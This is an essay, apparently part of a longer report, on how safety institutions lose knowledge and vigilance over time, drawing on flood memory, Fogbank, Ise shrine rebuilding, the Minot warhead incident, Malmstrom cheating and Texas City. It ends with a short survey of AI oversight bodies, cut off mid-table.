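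Hospitals offer evidence on a smaller scale. In 2004, intensive care units in Michigan began using a short checklist for inserting tubes into large veins, and staff could stop a doctor who skipped a step. Within 18 months, the average rate of bloodstream infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of use. But the program changed several things at once and had no comparison group. In a similar English program, infections fell about as fast in units that had not yet joined, so the checklist and the power to stop doctors may explain only part of the drop.

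After *Columbia*, NASA gave its engineering and safety chiefs more independence, and the shuttle flew 22 more times without a disaster before it retired in 2011. That is weak evidence of improvement, because even at the earlier rate of two disasters in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was 68 percent.

Barkett and colleagues recommend that managers at AI companies answer safety objections in writing, and that the objections also go to someone outside the production chain. If Ray's superiors had been required to answer his memos in writing, one of them would have had to explain in 1978 why the joint was good enough.

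NASA came close to this in 2006. Its chief engineer and its head of safety both formally opposed launching the second shuttle flight after the loss of *Columbia* because foam was still a danger. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and explained publicly that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The shuttle's safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but the public could see who had accepted the risk and why.

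Officials can answer a warning without acting on it. American diplomats have had an official channel for dissent since 1971, and senior officials are expected to reply. In July 2021 about two dozen diplomats used it to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse. The secretary of state replied, but Kabul fell in August with the evacuation still unfinished. No study seems to have measured how often a written reply changes a decision, and many people never object because they expect to be punished or ignored. An institution that adopts the procedure should protect those who use it and publish how many objections led to a change.

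## Passing knowledge from one generation of staff to the next

Written limits and signed waivers are useful only while staff understand what the limits are for. Within two work generations, everyone who saw the last disaster may have retired, perhaps long before the next one comes. Some of the best measurements of how quickly such knowledge fades come from studies of floods, because where people build shows how seriously they take the danger.

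### How quickly people forget a flood

In *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019) studied where 1,293 Czech towns and villages were built. They chose seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845 on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. For each flood, they measured the height above the nearest watercourse of each settlement founded in the 25 years before it or the 50 years after it.

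In the first 25 years after a flood, people founded settlements on higher ground than before. In the next 25 years, they went back to building at roughly the old height, and the third and fourth generations showed no further trend. Fanta and colleagues conclude that flood memory depends on living witnesses, and that written chronicles do not change where later generations build.

The comparison area weakens that conclusion. The researchers meant to compare the Vltava basin with the rest of the Czech Republic, but new settlements in the rest of the country also moved uphill, and by more. They think many of the floods hit both areas, which is plausible but leaves the study without a real control group. Among 252 settlements in valleys with mapped flood zones, they also found no significant difference between the share built inside the zones before a flood and the share built there afterwards.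 Founders may have known that higher ground was safer but not how high they needed to build, since hardly anyone mapped flood zones before the twentieth century.

People may also have remembered the floods and built near the river anyway, because they needed water every day, while a great flood came once in several generations. The real settlements were almost always closer to the water level than sites that a computer picked at random. Safe land also became scarcer as the population grew after 1655. Some medieval founding dates are accurate only to within a century, which is too imprecise for 25-year periods, although most of the sample is from later centuries with better records.

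*The Value of Empirical Data for Estimating the Parameters* (Barendrecht, Viglione and colleagues, 2019) estimates how quickly households in Dresden, on the river Elbe in Germany, forget about floods. In its model, households' awareness of flooding jumps when a flood causes damage and then fades by a constant fraction each year. Preparedness, the share of possible precautions that households have taken, rises with awareness and then fades at its own rate. The researchers fitted the model to river records from 1798 to 2013, as well as surveys and other data. They estimated a half-life of about 17 years for awareness and 34.5 years for preparedness. Earlier studies had put the half-life of awareness at only 7 to 10 years.

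With a half-life of *h* years, the fraction left after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*h*). After a century without a flood, about 2 percent of the awareness and 13 percent of the preparedness would remain. Dresden had gone more than 50 years without a damaging flood when the Elbe rose in 2002, and in the model, both were close to zero by then.

These half-lives rest on thin data. The figures for awareness come from telephone surveys after the floods of 2002, 2006 and 2013, and the 2006 survey reached only 21 households. Barendrecht and colleagues also assumed from the start that preparedness fades more slowly than awareness, so they could use the data to estimate the difference but not to test whether it exists. The assumption is plausible, though, because a water barrier can stay in the cellar after its owner has stopped worrying about floods.

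Marking a flood on buildings may help people remember it. In *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343*, Kiss, Viglione and colleagues (2026) identified 16 major floods between late 1341 and 1343, including four of a size expected only once in 500 to 1,000 years. Only one, the Magdalena Flood of July 1342, stayed in public memory. Local authorities in Germany had put up flood marks and plaques for it on well-known buildings. Nobody set such marks in Prague for the Candlemas Flood of February 1342, which destroyed two-thirds of the city's stone bridge.

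Kiss and colleagues acknowledge that the marks may not be the reason. Chroniclers tended to dwell on a single catastrophe, and people may have seen the later floods as a continuation of it. The Magdalena Flood may also have been the largest, and people are more likely to put up a plaque for a flood that already seems exceptional.

After the flood of 1342, builders in Prague gave the replacement bridge, the Charles Bridge, broader and higher arches, and raised the riverbanks by up to nine meters. These defenses work even though people forgot the flood. But an engineer who wanted to lower the arches would need to know why they are high, and couldn't learn that from the bridge alone.

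### Fogbank and the loss of skill

Staff can remember a danger but lose the ability to do anything about it. For example, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made a classified material code-named Fogbank for the W76 submarine missile warhead from 1975 to 1989. When the government set out to refurbish the warheads about a decade later, it could not make the material again. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency in charge had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The problem delayed the refurbishment by at least a year and cost about $69 million.

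Engineers eventually reconstructed the process, but some of the new Fogbank was still faulty. According to an account that Los Alamos National Laboratory published the same year, the original raw material had contained an essential impurity, which a modern cleaning step was removing. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered, so better records would have saved time but could not have included this fact. The plant might still have preserved what it needed to make Fogbank by saving samples of the raw material or making a small batch every few years.

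Researchers have measured this kind of organizational forgetting in factories. Workers usually need fewer hours to build each ship or aircraft as they gain experience, so a rise in hours after a slowdown suggests that they have forgotten something. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated that American shipyards in the Second World War kept only about 75 percent of their know-how from one month to the next. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have 3 percent left after a year (0.75^12). Peter Thompson reanalyzed the shipyards in 2007 with better data and found a much slower loss of roughly 4 to 6 percent a month, which would leave about half after a year. In 2000 Lanier Benkard found that Lockheed kept 61 percent of its experience building the L-1011 airliner from one year to the next. At that rate, 8 percent would be left after five years without production.

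A safety institution shouldn't use these rates directly, because hours per ship is a narrow measure and wartime shipyards had very high staff turnover. But all three studies found that experience fades without use, and it faded much faster than flood awareness did in Dresden. A safety institution is most at risk of losing the skills it needs only in rare emergencies, such as closing a dike breach or treating thousands of patients at once. Automation can have a similar effect, because the work continues but the staff stop practicing it.

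### The Nuclear Energy Agency's 35 mechanisms

Nuclear waste planners have thought more systematically than most about how to pass on knowledge. A sealed repository should stay safe even if everyone forgets it, but people who know where it is are less likely to drill into it. From 2011 to 2018, the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, ran a project on preserving this knowledge. Its final report is *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019).

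The project looked at cases in which organizations had lost information about waste and contaminated sites. The main causes were weak rules, lack of money, staff leaving, carelessness and, in some cases, people who wanted others to forget what had happened. Decaying paper and technical failures mattered least. Where nobody had deliberately tried to preserve information, it was lost within decades. Some of it still existed, but nobody could find or understand it.

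All 12 countries in the project's survey of regulations required operators to keep some records, but none required anyone to maintain the ability to understand them. Scanning the records doesn't solve the problem, because digital files need constant maintenance. The Digital Preservation Coalition classes the records of quasi-governmental agencies as critically endangered.

The NEA proposes 35 mechanisms in nine groups:

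| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Record sets and summary files | 2 | Key information file, set of essential records |
| Memory institutions | 3 | Archives, libraries, museums |
| Markers | 5 | Monuments, buried markers |
| Time capsules | 3 | Sealed containers, some with a planned opening date |
| Culture, education and art | 8 | School lessons, local history societies, commemorations |
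| Knowledge management | 3 | Recording what experts know, finding out which knowledge is at risk |
| Oversight provisions | 3 | Monitoring, land-use controls, clear responsibilities |
| International mechanisms | 6 | Shared standards, joint training, international archives |
| Regulatory framework | 2 | National law, controls on nuclear material |

The agency doesn't expect any one of these to work alone, so it recommends combining several that use different materials, places and people, and having each refer to the others. A fire in the national archive, for example, won't destroy a village tradition. Having several overseers protects against a single failure in the same way.

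The project invented two of the mechanisms itself. The *key information file* is a document of about 40 pages that explains to non-specialists where a repository is, what it contains and why it was built. Town halls, schools and libraries would hold copies. The *set of essential records* is a much larger selection from the more than 10,000 records that a repository is likely to generate. It should contain enough detail for future experts to check the site's safety for themselves. At least two copies should exist, one in the national archives.

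The hard part of passing on knowledge is deciding what is essential. NEA's *Preservation of Key Experimental Datasets for Nuclear Safety* (2026) tries to identify the nuclear research data that future safety assessments will need most.

Knowledge management, the group of methods that deals most directly with staff skills, is the weakest part of the list for most safety institutions. The NEA considers these methods suitable mainly for the short term, before a repository closes. Unlike a closed repository, a flood board or a reactor inspectorate can't do without experts for long periods.

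The NEA's follow-up work has concentrated on local communities and archives. Its *Remembering the Past in the Future* (2025) summarizes a 2022 workshop at Tabloo, a visitor center near a planned disposal site in Dessel, Belgium. Belgium's national waste agency developed the center with local people to give residents a reason to keep visiting the place and talking about it.

The effort to preserve memory for centuries has been reorganized twice in about 15 years, less than one work generation. Two expert groups, one on archiving and one on public awareness, took over parts of the original project's work. They merged in October 2024 because their work increasingly overlapped, and the new group's mandate ran until October 2026. The original project found that information often gets lost when responsibility passes from one body to another, so these transfers are risky.

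### Japan's tsunami stones

Hundreds of stones on the coast of Japan commemorate past tsunamis and warn of future ones, according to 99% Invisible's *Tsunami Stones*. The oldest are nearly 600 years old. The best known stands below the village of Aneyoshi and reads, in translation, "Do not build any homes below this point." The tsunami of March 2011 did not reach the village.

A tsunami destroyed Aneyoshi in 1896, and people rebuilt the village in the same place on the shore. Forgetting can't explain this choice, because they still remembered the disaster. Another tsunami destroyed the village in 1933, when many adults would still have remembered the first. The villagers moved uphill and put up the stone only after this second disaster.

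The stone showed later generations how high was high enough, a marker that the founders of Czech settlements lacked. It also gave an instruction, whereas a plain memorial would only have recorded what had happened.

In many other places, people ignored the stones or didn't know about them. The NEA found that the stones worked best where people also kept the memory alive in other ways, such as storytelling, commemorations and place names like "Valley of Survivors." In Aneyoshi, children learn about the stones at school. A 12-year-old quoted in Long Now's *Centuries old tsunami warnings carved in stone* said the whole village climbed to higher ground in 2011.

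This is encouraging but weak evidence that a marker can carry a warning for centuries. Only 78 years, or about four work generations, separated the 1933 and 2011 tsunamis, and another in 1960 had reminded people of the danger. Aneyoshi is also famous because its stone worked, so a fair test would compare all the villages with stones to similar villages without them. NEA's *Markers* studied the stones to learn how to mark waste repositories, where nothing like the 1960 tsunami will renew the warning.

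### Rebuilding the Ise shrine

The Ise shrine, in central Japan, is the country's most important Shinto shrine. Every 20 years, carpenters build new copies of its main buildings on plots beside the old ones, and craftspeople remake more than 1,500 treasures and garments. The practice began in 690. According to Japan House London's *Shikinen Sengū and the Okihiki Festival*, it has helped pass on specialized crafts and building techniques, and the current cycle, the 63rd, began in 2025 and will finish in 2033.

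The 20-year interval between rebuildings lets a carpenter help as an apprentice at 20, do the skilled work at 40 and supervise at 60. Each rebuilding therefore brings together people at all three stages, and the masters have to teach the apprentices because they can't do all the work themselves. If the interval were 60 years, almost nobody would have done the job before. Building next to the old shrine also lets carpenters check their work against a finished example.

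The tradition has not been continuous. When money ran out during the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, the inner shrine went without a full rebuilding from 1462 to 1585, and the outer shrine from 1434 to 1563. Each gap lasted about six work generations, long enough for everyone who had taken part in the last rebuilding to die. Builders could start again because they had written descriptions, some from the early ninth century, and because carpenters elsewhere still used many of the same skills. But some details changed. After the Second World War, the shrine postponed the rebuilding due in 1949 to 1953.

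Ise's craftspeople also benefit from guaranteed work, which most temple builders lack. Bansho Inoue, a Japanese company that specialized in building and restoring temples and shrines, went bankrupt in November 2026, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Traditionsreiche Tempelrestaurierung in Japan verliert weiteren spezialisierten Handwerksbetrieb*. The rebuilding is also more popular with the public than most maintenance programs. Local people haul timber to the shrine in a festival, and a large crowd turned out in August 2026 when Princess Aiko came to attend one of the events (News On Japan, *Princess Aiko Arrives in Mie for Historic Ise Jingu Ritual*).

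A safety institution can copy Ise's schedule, but the carpenters there have an easier task in one respect, because they try to reproduce the same building and can see whether they have succeeded. An inspectorate has to change its methods as the danger changes, so its new staff need to learn both the methods and the reasons for them.

### A handover procedure

Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure for handing a safety institution's knowledge from one generation of staff to the next, but the evidence from floods, factories and Ise suggests what such a procedure should include.

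For each important rule, staff should write down what harm it prevents, what evidence supports it, which alternatives earlier staff rejected, and what change in circumstances would make the rule wrong. That last entry might have helped the province of Groningen notice, before the flood of 1717, that its dike rules were out of date. The institution could follow the Nuclear Energy Agency and keep a short summary for everyone and detailed records for experts. It should also keep physical samples, old instruments and examples of failed work because, as with Fogbank, the staff may not know which details matter.

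Experts who write instructions often leave out what seems obvious to them. It is therefore better for the successor to write the first draft, after watching and doing the work, and for the expert to correct it.

Before an expert leaves, the successor should do the whole job using only the written record while the expert watches without helping. Every question the successor asks points to a gap in the record. The institution should rehearse rare tasks the same way, including those it has never had to do for real. These rehearsals overlap with emergency drills, but they are meant to teach the work, whereas drills mainly test whether people respond in time.

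How often a team should rehearse a rare task depends on how quickly its members leave. Suppose five people rehearse the task together, and each has a 5 percent chance of leaving in any given year. On average, about 64 percent will have left after 20 years, which fits the definition of a work generation. If at least one is still there at the next rehearsal, that person can teach four others. If all five have left, the new team has only the records.

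| Years between rehearsals | Share of the team still there next time | Chance that at least one is | Chance of an unbroken chain for 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 10 | 60% | 99% | 81% |
| 20 | 36% | 89% | 32% |
| 40 | 13% | 50% | 3% |

Ise's interval would be too long for a team this small. Training ten people instead of five would raise the 20-year figure from 32 percent to 89 percent, so a larger team can partly make up for less frequent practice. But the calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that people leave independently and that someone who did the task once, ten years ago, can still teach it. In practice, a budget cut or a wave of retirements can remove a whole team at once. A reasonable starting point is a full rehearsal every five years, with practice of the hardest parts every year. The interval should be shorter where the technology changes quickly,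 as in AI.

New staff can recite a rule without knowing what it is for. A better test of understanding is to give them a case that the people who wrote the rule didn't foresee. For example, new engineers could consider a shuttle flight on which hot gas damaged the first O-ring in a joint but the second held. An engineer who has only memorized the rule about backups might say that the joint worked, while one who understands the rule will say that the damage used up part of the safety margin and that flights should stop until engineers know what caused it.

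Some of the cases should involve an old rule that ought to be dropped, as with the tuberculosis sanatoriums. A trainee has misunderstood the sanatoriums' purpose if they would have kept them all open, or closed them without arranging for anyone to supervise the patients at home.

If the institution's work depends on people outside it, the test should include them. The US Department of Energy's Office of Legacy Management, which looks after closed nuclear sites, relies on local officials to stop people from digging or drilling in the wrong place. The NEA notes that the office can check those restrictions by submitting a fake application for a permit to drill a water well. If an official approves it, the restriction is not being enforced.

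Someone who doesn't manage the successors should grade their tests, and the departing expert should stay available, with pay, until the successors pass. When no one on staff can explain a rule and the reason isn't in the records, the institution should keep following the rule for now, assign someone to find out what it was for, and set a date for deciding whether to keep it.

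## Testing whether the institution would still notice a threat

The fake drilling application is an injected test, a fake threat placed in the normal workload to measure whether staff catch it. Staff who know every rule and the reason for it can still miss a real threat, because people are bad at noticing things they rarely see.

### Why people miss rare events

In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps and press a key whenever it jumped twice as far, which it did occasionally. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second, and the miss rate stayed near that level for the rest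 of the two-hour session. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive for that long. The decline largely disappeared when Mackworth told volunteers after each jump whether they had caught it.

Airport screeners and radiologists have a different task, because an X-ray image stays on the screen until they decide to move on. They still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images, a little like X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found the same effect with letters, road hazards and medical images.

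One explanation for missing rare targets is that people get used to answering "nothing there" and do it too fast. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let searchers take back their last answer, and most of the extra misses went away. But when Wolfe's group tried this with more realistic luggage images, many misses remained. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* therefore treats this explanation as true only in some circumstances. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and concluded that they missed rare targets mainly because their attention had drifted.

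Even trained experts miss more threats when threats are rare. Only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America are likely to have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms showing cancer to a hospital's normal screening workload. The radiologists missed 30 percent of them. When radiologists from the same group read those mammograms in a set where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12 percent.

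*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives a miss rate of up to 95 percent for baggage screeners. That figure comes from undercover tests in 2015, in which investigators got fake weapons and explosives through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The figure is worrying, but it covers the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so it isn't comparable with the laboratory results.

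Remedies for missing rare targets have been disappointing. Wolfe and colleagues tried several, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to slow down. Only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done helped, and it also led to more false alarms. Offering unequal rewards for different targets improves detection of rare ones, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*. Falsely telling people they missed something can also help, but an institution that lied to its inspectors this way would soon lose their trust. It can get much the same benefit honestly by giving them fake threats to find.

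### What fifty fake threats can show

Many airports test their screeners with software that adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners who flag the bag immediately see a message that the threat was fake, and those who clear it see a message that they missed one. The airport also gets a record of the misses.

Suppose one item in a million is a real threat and an inspector checks 10,000 items a year. The inspector will meet a real threat once a century on average, and has about a one-in-three chance of meeting at least one in a 40-year career. If the inspector lets one through, nobody will know unless it does harm.

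If the institution adds 50 fake threats a year and the inspector misses five, the estimated miss rate is 10 percent. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 3 to 22 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval). That range is too wide to rank inspectors or to tell whether one has become slightly worse since last year. Pooling results from several inspectors narrows it. If 20 inspectors together miss 100 of 1,000 fakes, the interval is 8 to 12 percent.

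Tests reveal a complete lapse much faster. At fifty tests a year, or about one a week, an inspector who has stopped looking will miss three in a row within about three weeks. An inspector who normally misses 10 percent of tests has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing any given three. Detecting a lapse quickly may matter more than estimating the miss rate precisely, because short lapses expose the public to much less risk than long ones.

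The fakes also make threats more common, raising them from one item in a million to about one in 200. But that is still below the 1 percent at which Wolfe's volunteers missed 30 percent of targets, so the tests will probably do more to measure missed threats than to reduce them. Raising the share of threats to 10 percent would take about 1,100 fakes a year for each inspector. Adding a second inspector may improve detection just as much. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known targets into breast screening did not work better than having two people read each image.

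Counting only misses can mislead, because an inspector can avoid misses by flagging everything. *Beyond detection rate* criticizes the field of attention research for often failing to separate poor attention from reluctance to raise an alarm. Two inspectors might each catch 90 percent of the fakes, while one flags 100 harmless items a year and the other flags 2,000. If colleagues had to open every flagged item, the second inspector would be nearly useless, and colleagues might start ignoring the alarms.

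The estimated miss rate also applies only to threats that resemble the fakes. Screeners can learn to recognize a small library of images, and a smuggler will look for something the screeners haven't seen. People outside the institution should therefore invent new fakes regularly. Some tests should also cover the whole process, as the undercover tests of 2015 did. The Trial of the Pyx does this too, since the jury tests real coins from the Mint.

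Vigilance also requires acting on a threat once it is noticed, and drills test whether staff do. The most useful measurement is usually the time between the first warning and an order from someone with the power to give it. In New York's tuberculosis epidemic, that took five years. Announced drills mostly show how well people prepare for drills, so some need to be unannounced.

Surprise drills can also confuse staff about whether a threat is real. On September 11, 2001, American air defense staff had an exercise scheduled, and one of them asked whether the first hijacking was "real-world or exercise." In January 2018 a worker in Hawaii mistook an unannounced drill for a real missile attack and sent a warning to phones across the state. Officials took 38 minutes to send a correction. Someone who knows about the drill should always be able to end it and to stop a mistaken response before it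 reaches the public.

### The six warheads from Minot

Inspections can decay like the work they check. In August 2007 the US Air Force was flying unarmed cruise missiles, twelve at a time, from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Staff at Minot swapped one set of six missiles for another but did not update their daily worksheets, so the old set stayed on the list with its nuclear warheads still in place. A B-52 bomber carried the six warheads more than 1,400 miles, and nobody noticed they were missing for over 36 hours, according to the chairman's opening statement in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008).

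Four groups at Minot should have caught the mistake. The crew that opened the storage building did not check the missiles properly, and the towing crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew did not follow the procedure for checking them either, according to the *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. If each group had missed armed missiles 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would have missed them once in 10,000 times. But they all expected unarmed missiles, so the checks were far from independent. At Barksdale, a crew that followed the procedure found the warheads.

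Crews had been trimming the checks for years. Unarmed missiles once had placards on several sides and orange cones around them, but by 2007 a single sheet of paper somewhere on the rack was enough. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes and been finished before any other work began, but crews had started hitching up the trailer during it. Some staff did not think that an instruction to "verify" the payload required them to look at it.

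Inspectors regularly examined this kind of work and did not object. The Defense Science Board's *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008) found no inspection that had questioned the loss of formal handovers, in which each crew used to sign for the weapons by serial number. The Air Force had held no nuclear readiness inspections of bomber units from 1992 to 1996, then resumed them half as often as before, and some of these involved preparing only one aircraft. General Larry Welch, who led the panel behind the report, told senators that the scope had narrowed until the inspections "don't really demonstrate operational readiness" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*).

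Inspections after the incident should have been much stricter. Units passed 20 of the 21 inspections held between September 2007 and April 2008. Independent inspectors from another defense agency took part and judged five of the units unsatisfactory, but only the military service's own rating counted. The independent reports did not go to the department's senior leaders for review.

The Defense Science Board had few complaints about the Navy's inspections of its missile submarine crews. The Navy sent 12 to 15 inspectors for three or four days, while the Air Force sent 65 to 80 for six to eight days. An air base takes more work to inspect than a submarine crew, but the extra inspectors had not made the Air Force's inspections strict. Navy inspectors had to cite a written rule for each finding, and the independent inspectors' findings went into the same report as everyone else's.

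In 1995, twelve years before the flight from Minot, an advisory committee warned that the bomber units' nuclear experience would be "short lived" unless the Air Force deliberately renewed it. The Air Force had closed the command that specialized in nuclear weapons three years before the warning.

### Cheating on the missile tests

The Air Force responded to Minot with many more inspections, but in January 2014 it revealed that officers who operated nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. Nobody running the tests had noticed the cheating. Investigators in a drug case came across the answers on officers' phones.

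An Air Force inquiry into cheating by missile officers substantiated 79 of the 88 cases it reviewed, including those of officers who knew about the cheating and said nothing, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). The base had roughly 200 missile officers, and the cheating may have gone back to November 2011. Nine commanders lost their posts and the head of the missile wing resigned, although none of them had taken part. A review in 2013 had rated the nuclear force "thoroughly professional," according to PBS.

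Officers took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions. The pass mark was 90 percent, but some commanders based promotions only on the scores, so officers felt they had to get everything right. An officer who knows 97 percent of the answers has a 40 percent chance of a perfect score on one test and a 6 percent chance of perfect scores on all three in a month. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the force, said that none of the cheaters had needed help to pass.

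A retest supports him. *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that 95.6 percent of the 472 missile officers across the force who took it passed, in line with past results. The officers presumably studied hard because the exam was being watched closely. Still, if the pass rate was about the same with and without widespread cheating, commanders had never learned much from it.

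It is also unclear whether Malmstrom was the only base affected. Wilson said the evidence did not lead to any other base. But when reporters asked whether investigators had done any forensic checks at other bases, he described only questioning officers and following leads.

Welch and a retired admiral, John Harvey, then led an outside review of the nuclear forces for the Department of Defense (2014). They wrote that the system had "degenerated into 'inspection is the mission.'" Tests of whether people could do a job had turned into "career-defining events." Sailors told them that if too many people passed, outsiders concluded that the test was too easy, so examiners made it harder. Commanders kept up paperwork that the rules no longer required, to protect themselves against inspectors.

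In seven years the Air Force had gone from inspections that missed serious faults to inspections in which units were too afraid to be honest. More frequent testing did not help when the results decided people's careers, because staff had a reason to hide the weaknesses the tests were supposed to find. The Air Force made the written tests pass or fail and gave more weight to watching crews at work. This was sensible, though crews may perform better than usual when they know an evaluator is in the room.

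### Texas City's good safety record

Nobody has to cheat for the figures to mislead. They can be accurate and measure a different danger from the one that matters.

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. At one point the gauge showed about 8 feet of liquid when the real level was 158 feet, and a backup alarm failed. The tower overflowed, and an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

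Eight months before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the refinery's managers told a visiting BP executive that their injury rate was the "best ever." Three workers had died there in 2004, and BP's senior managers had considered intervening but held back because injury rates were improving.

An injury rate mostly reflects everyday accidents such as falls. Explosions have other causes, including corroded pipes and broken gauges. Suppose neglect raises a plant's yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. The plant would still have no explosion in 19 years out of 20, and in those years its injury rate would not reflect the increased risk.

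Other figures at Texas City were getting worse. Leaks and similar accidental releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Better reporting can produce a rise like that, but according to the refinery's own business plan, staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences. In the five years before the explosion, liquid in the tower rose above the gauge's range during more than three-quarters of startups, and operators did not report it. By the end of 2004, managers had completed only a third of the repairs and other actions that followed from investigations of process accidents.

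Bonuses influenced what managers paid attention to. In 2002 the refinery completed 95 percent of its process safety actions on time. BP dropped this measure from the bonus formula in 2003, and by 2004 the figure was 79 percent. Restoring the measure might have raised the figure again, but it would not necessarily have made the plant safer, because staff already had a habit of ticking off safety tasks they had not done.

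Many people at the refinery knew it was dangerous. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months." Yet safety reports to BP's board left out all three of the refinery's major accidents in 2004.

The government regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, chose workplaces to inspect largely by their injury rates. It had made only one planned inspection of how Texas City controlled the risk of fires and explosions, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. Because the regulator relied on the same kind of statistic as BP, it could not make up for BP's mistake.

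### An audit of warning signs

Safety engineers distinguish lagging indicators, such as leaks and injuries, from leading indicators, which show whether people are doing the work that prevents such harm. An institution guarding against a rare threat has few lagging indicators, so it has to rely mostly on leading ones. The following audit needs only records that most institutions already keep, but any of its figures can make the institution look more or less vigilant than it is.

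| Warning sign | Why a good figure may be wrong | Why a bad figure may be wrong | Who most needs to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inspections overdue, and the age of the oldest | Managers moved the deadlines, or inspectors rushed | The institution has just added inspections | The head of the institution |
| Number of waivers renewed more than once | Staff break the rule without asking | A safe repair is waiting for a part | Someone with no responsibility for output |
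| Fall in serious findings per inspection | New inspectors are reporting trivial faults as serious | The sites really have become safer | An outside inspection team |
| Share of posts without a qualified person | Managers abolished the empty posts | The institution has just created new posts | Whoever sets the budget |
| Time since the last surprise drill | The drill was easy, or someone leaked the date | A real emergency has tested staff since | The governing board |

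Vacancies are easy to undercount. Welch and Harvey repeatedly saw data showing that nuclear units were fully staffed, while staff in those units described a shortage of people trained to do the work. The audit should therefore count qualified people, and someone outside the unit should check a few of the qualifications.

A fall in findings is the hardest sign to interpret, because it can mean either that sites are safer or that inspectors are less careful. An outside team can check which by inspecting a random sample of sites again soon after the regular inspectors leave. If the team revisits 30 sites and finds no serious fault that the inspectors missed, the inspectors could still be missing such faults at up to about 10 percent of sites. If it finds several, the institution has a problem, even if its own figures look good.

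An inspector's misses in these tests should go to that inspector and a trainer. They should not decide promotions, or the institution will invite the kind of cheating that happened at Malmstrom. An inspector who keeps missing fakes after retraining should move to other work. Totals for the whole institution should go to its head, its governing board and an outside reviewer at the same time, so that nobody in between can soften them. The institution should publish the totals once a year but keep secret which fakes got through, since that would help an attacker.

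Someone also has to act on the figures. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel said in the Department of Defense's *Statement on the Nuclear Enterprise Review & Reforms* that earlier reviews of the nuclear forces had "lacked clear follow-up mechanisms," so nobody checked whether the recommended changes had worked. A charter can set triggers in advance. For example, if a team goes a year without a surprise drill, or its miss rate on injected tests doubles, an outside team must test it within 30 days and publish what the institution will do about the result. These thresholds are guesses that the institution should adjust as results come in, but loosening them should require the outside reviewer's consent.

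## How AI oversight bodies measure up so far

The main bodies that oversee advanced AI are all less than five years old. None has faced the long quiet periods that wore down older safety institutions. But they have been through changes of government, been renamed and seen a year of alarming incidents, which gives some early evidence of how well their founders designed them.

### Four bodies and their powers

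Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and studies how to make them safer. It began in 2023 as a taskforce under Rishi Sunak's government and became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 ministers gave it its current name and told it to concentrate on crime and national security instead of issues such as bias. The institute is a directorate of the science ministry and has no founding law.

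The US Commerce Department set up a similar AI Safety Institute in late 2023, after an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in June the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI kept the job of testing models for national security dangers, under voluntary agreements with developers. The department also told it to defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

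The European Commission created its AI Office in early 2024. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (August 2026).

METR is an American nonprofit that split off from another research group in December 2023. It measures what AI systems can do and publishes its view of the risks. It has no legal powers, so it can examine a company's unreleased models only if the company agrees.

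| Body | Legal basis | Main source of money | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers' decision | Government budget | Testing models that developers agree to share |
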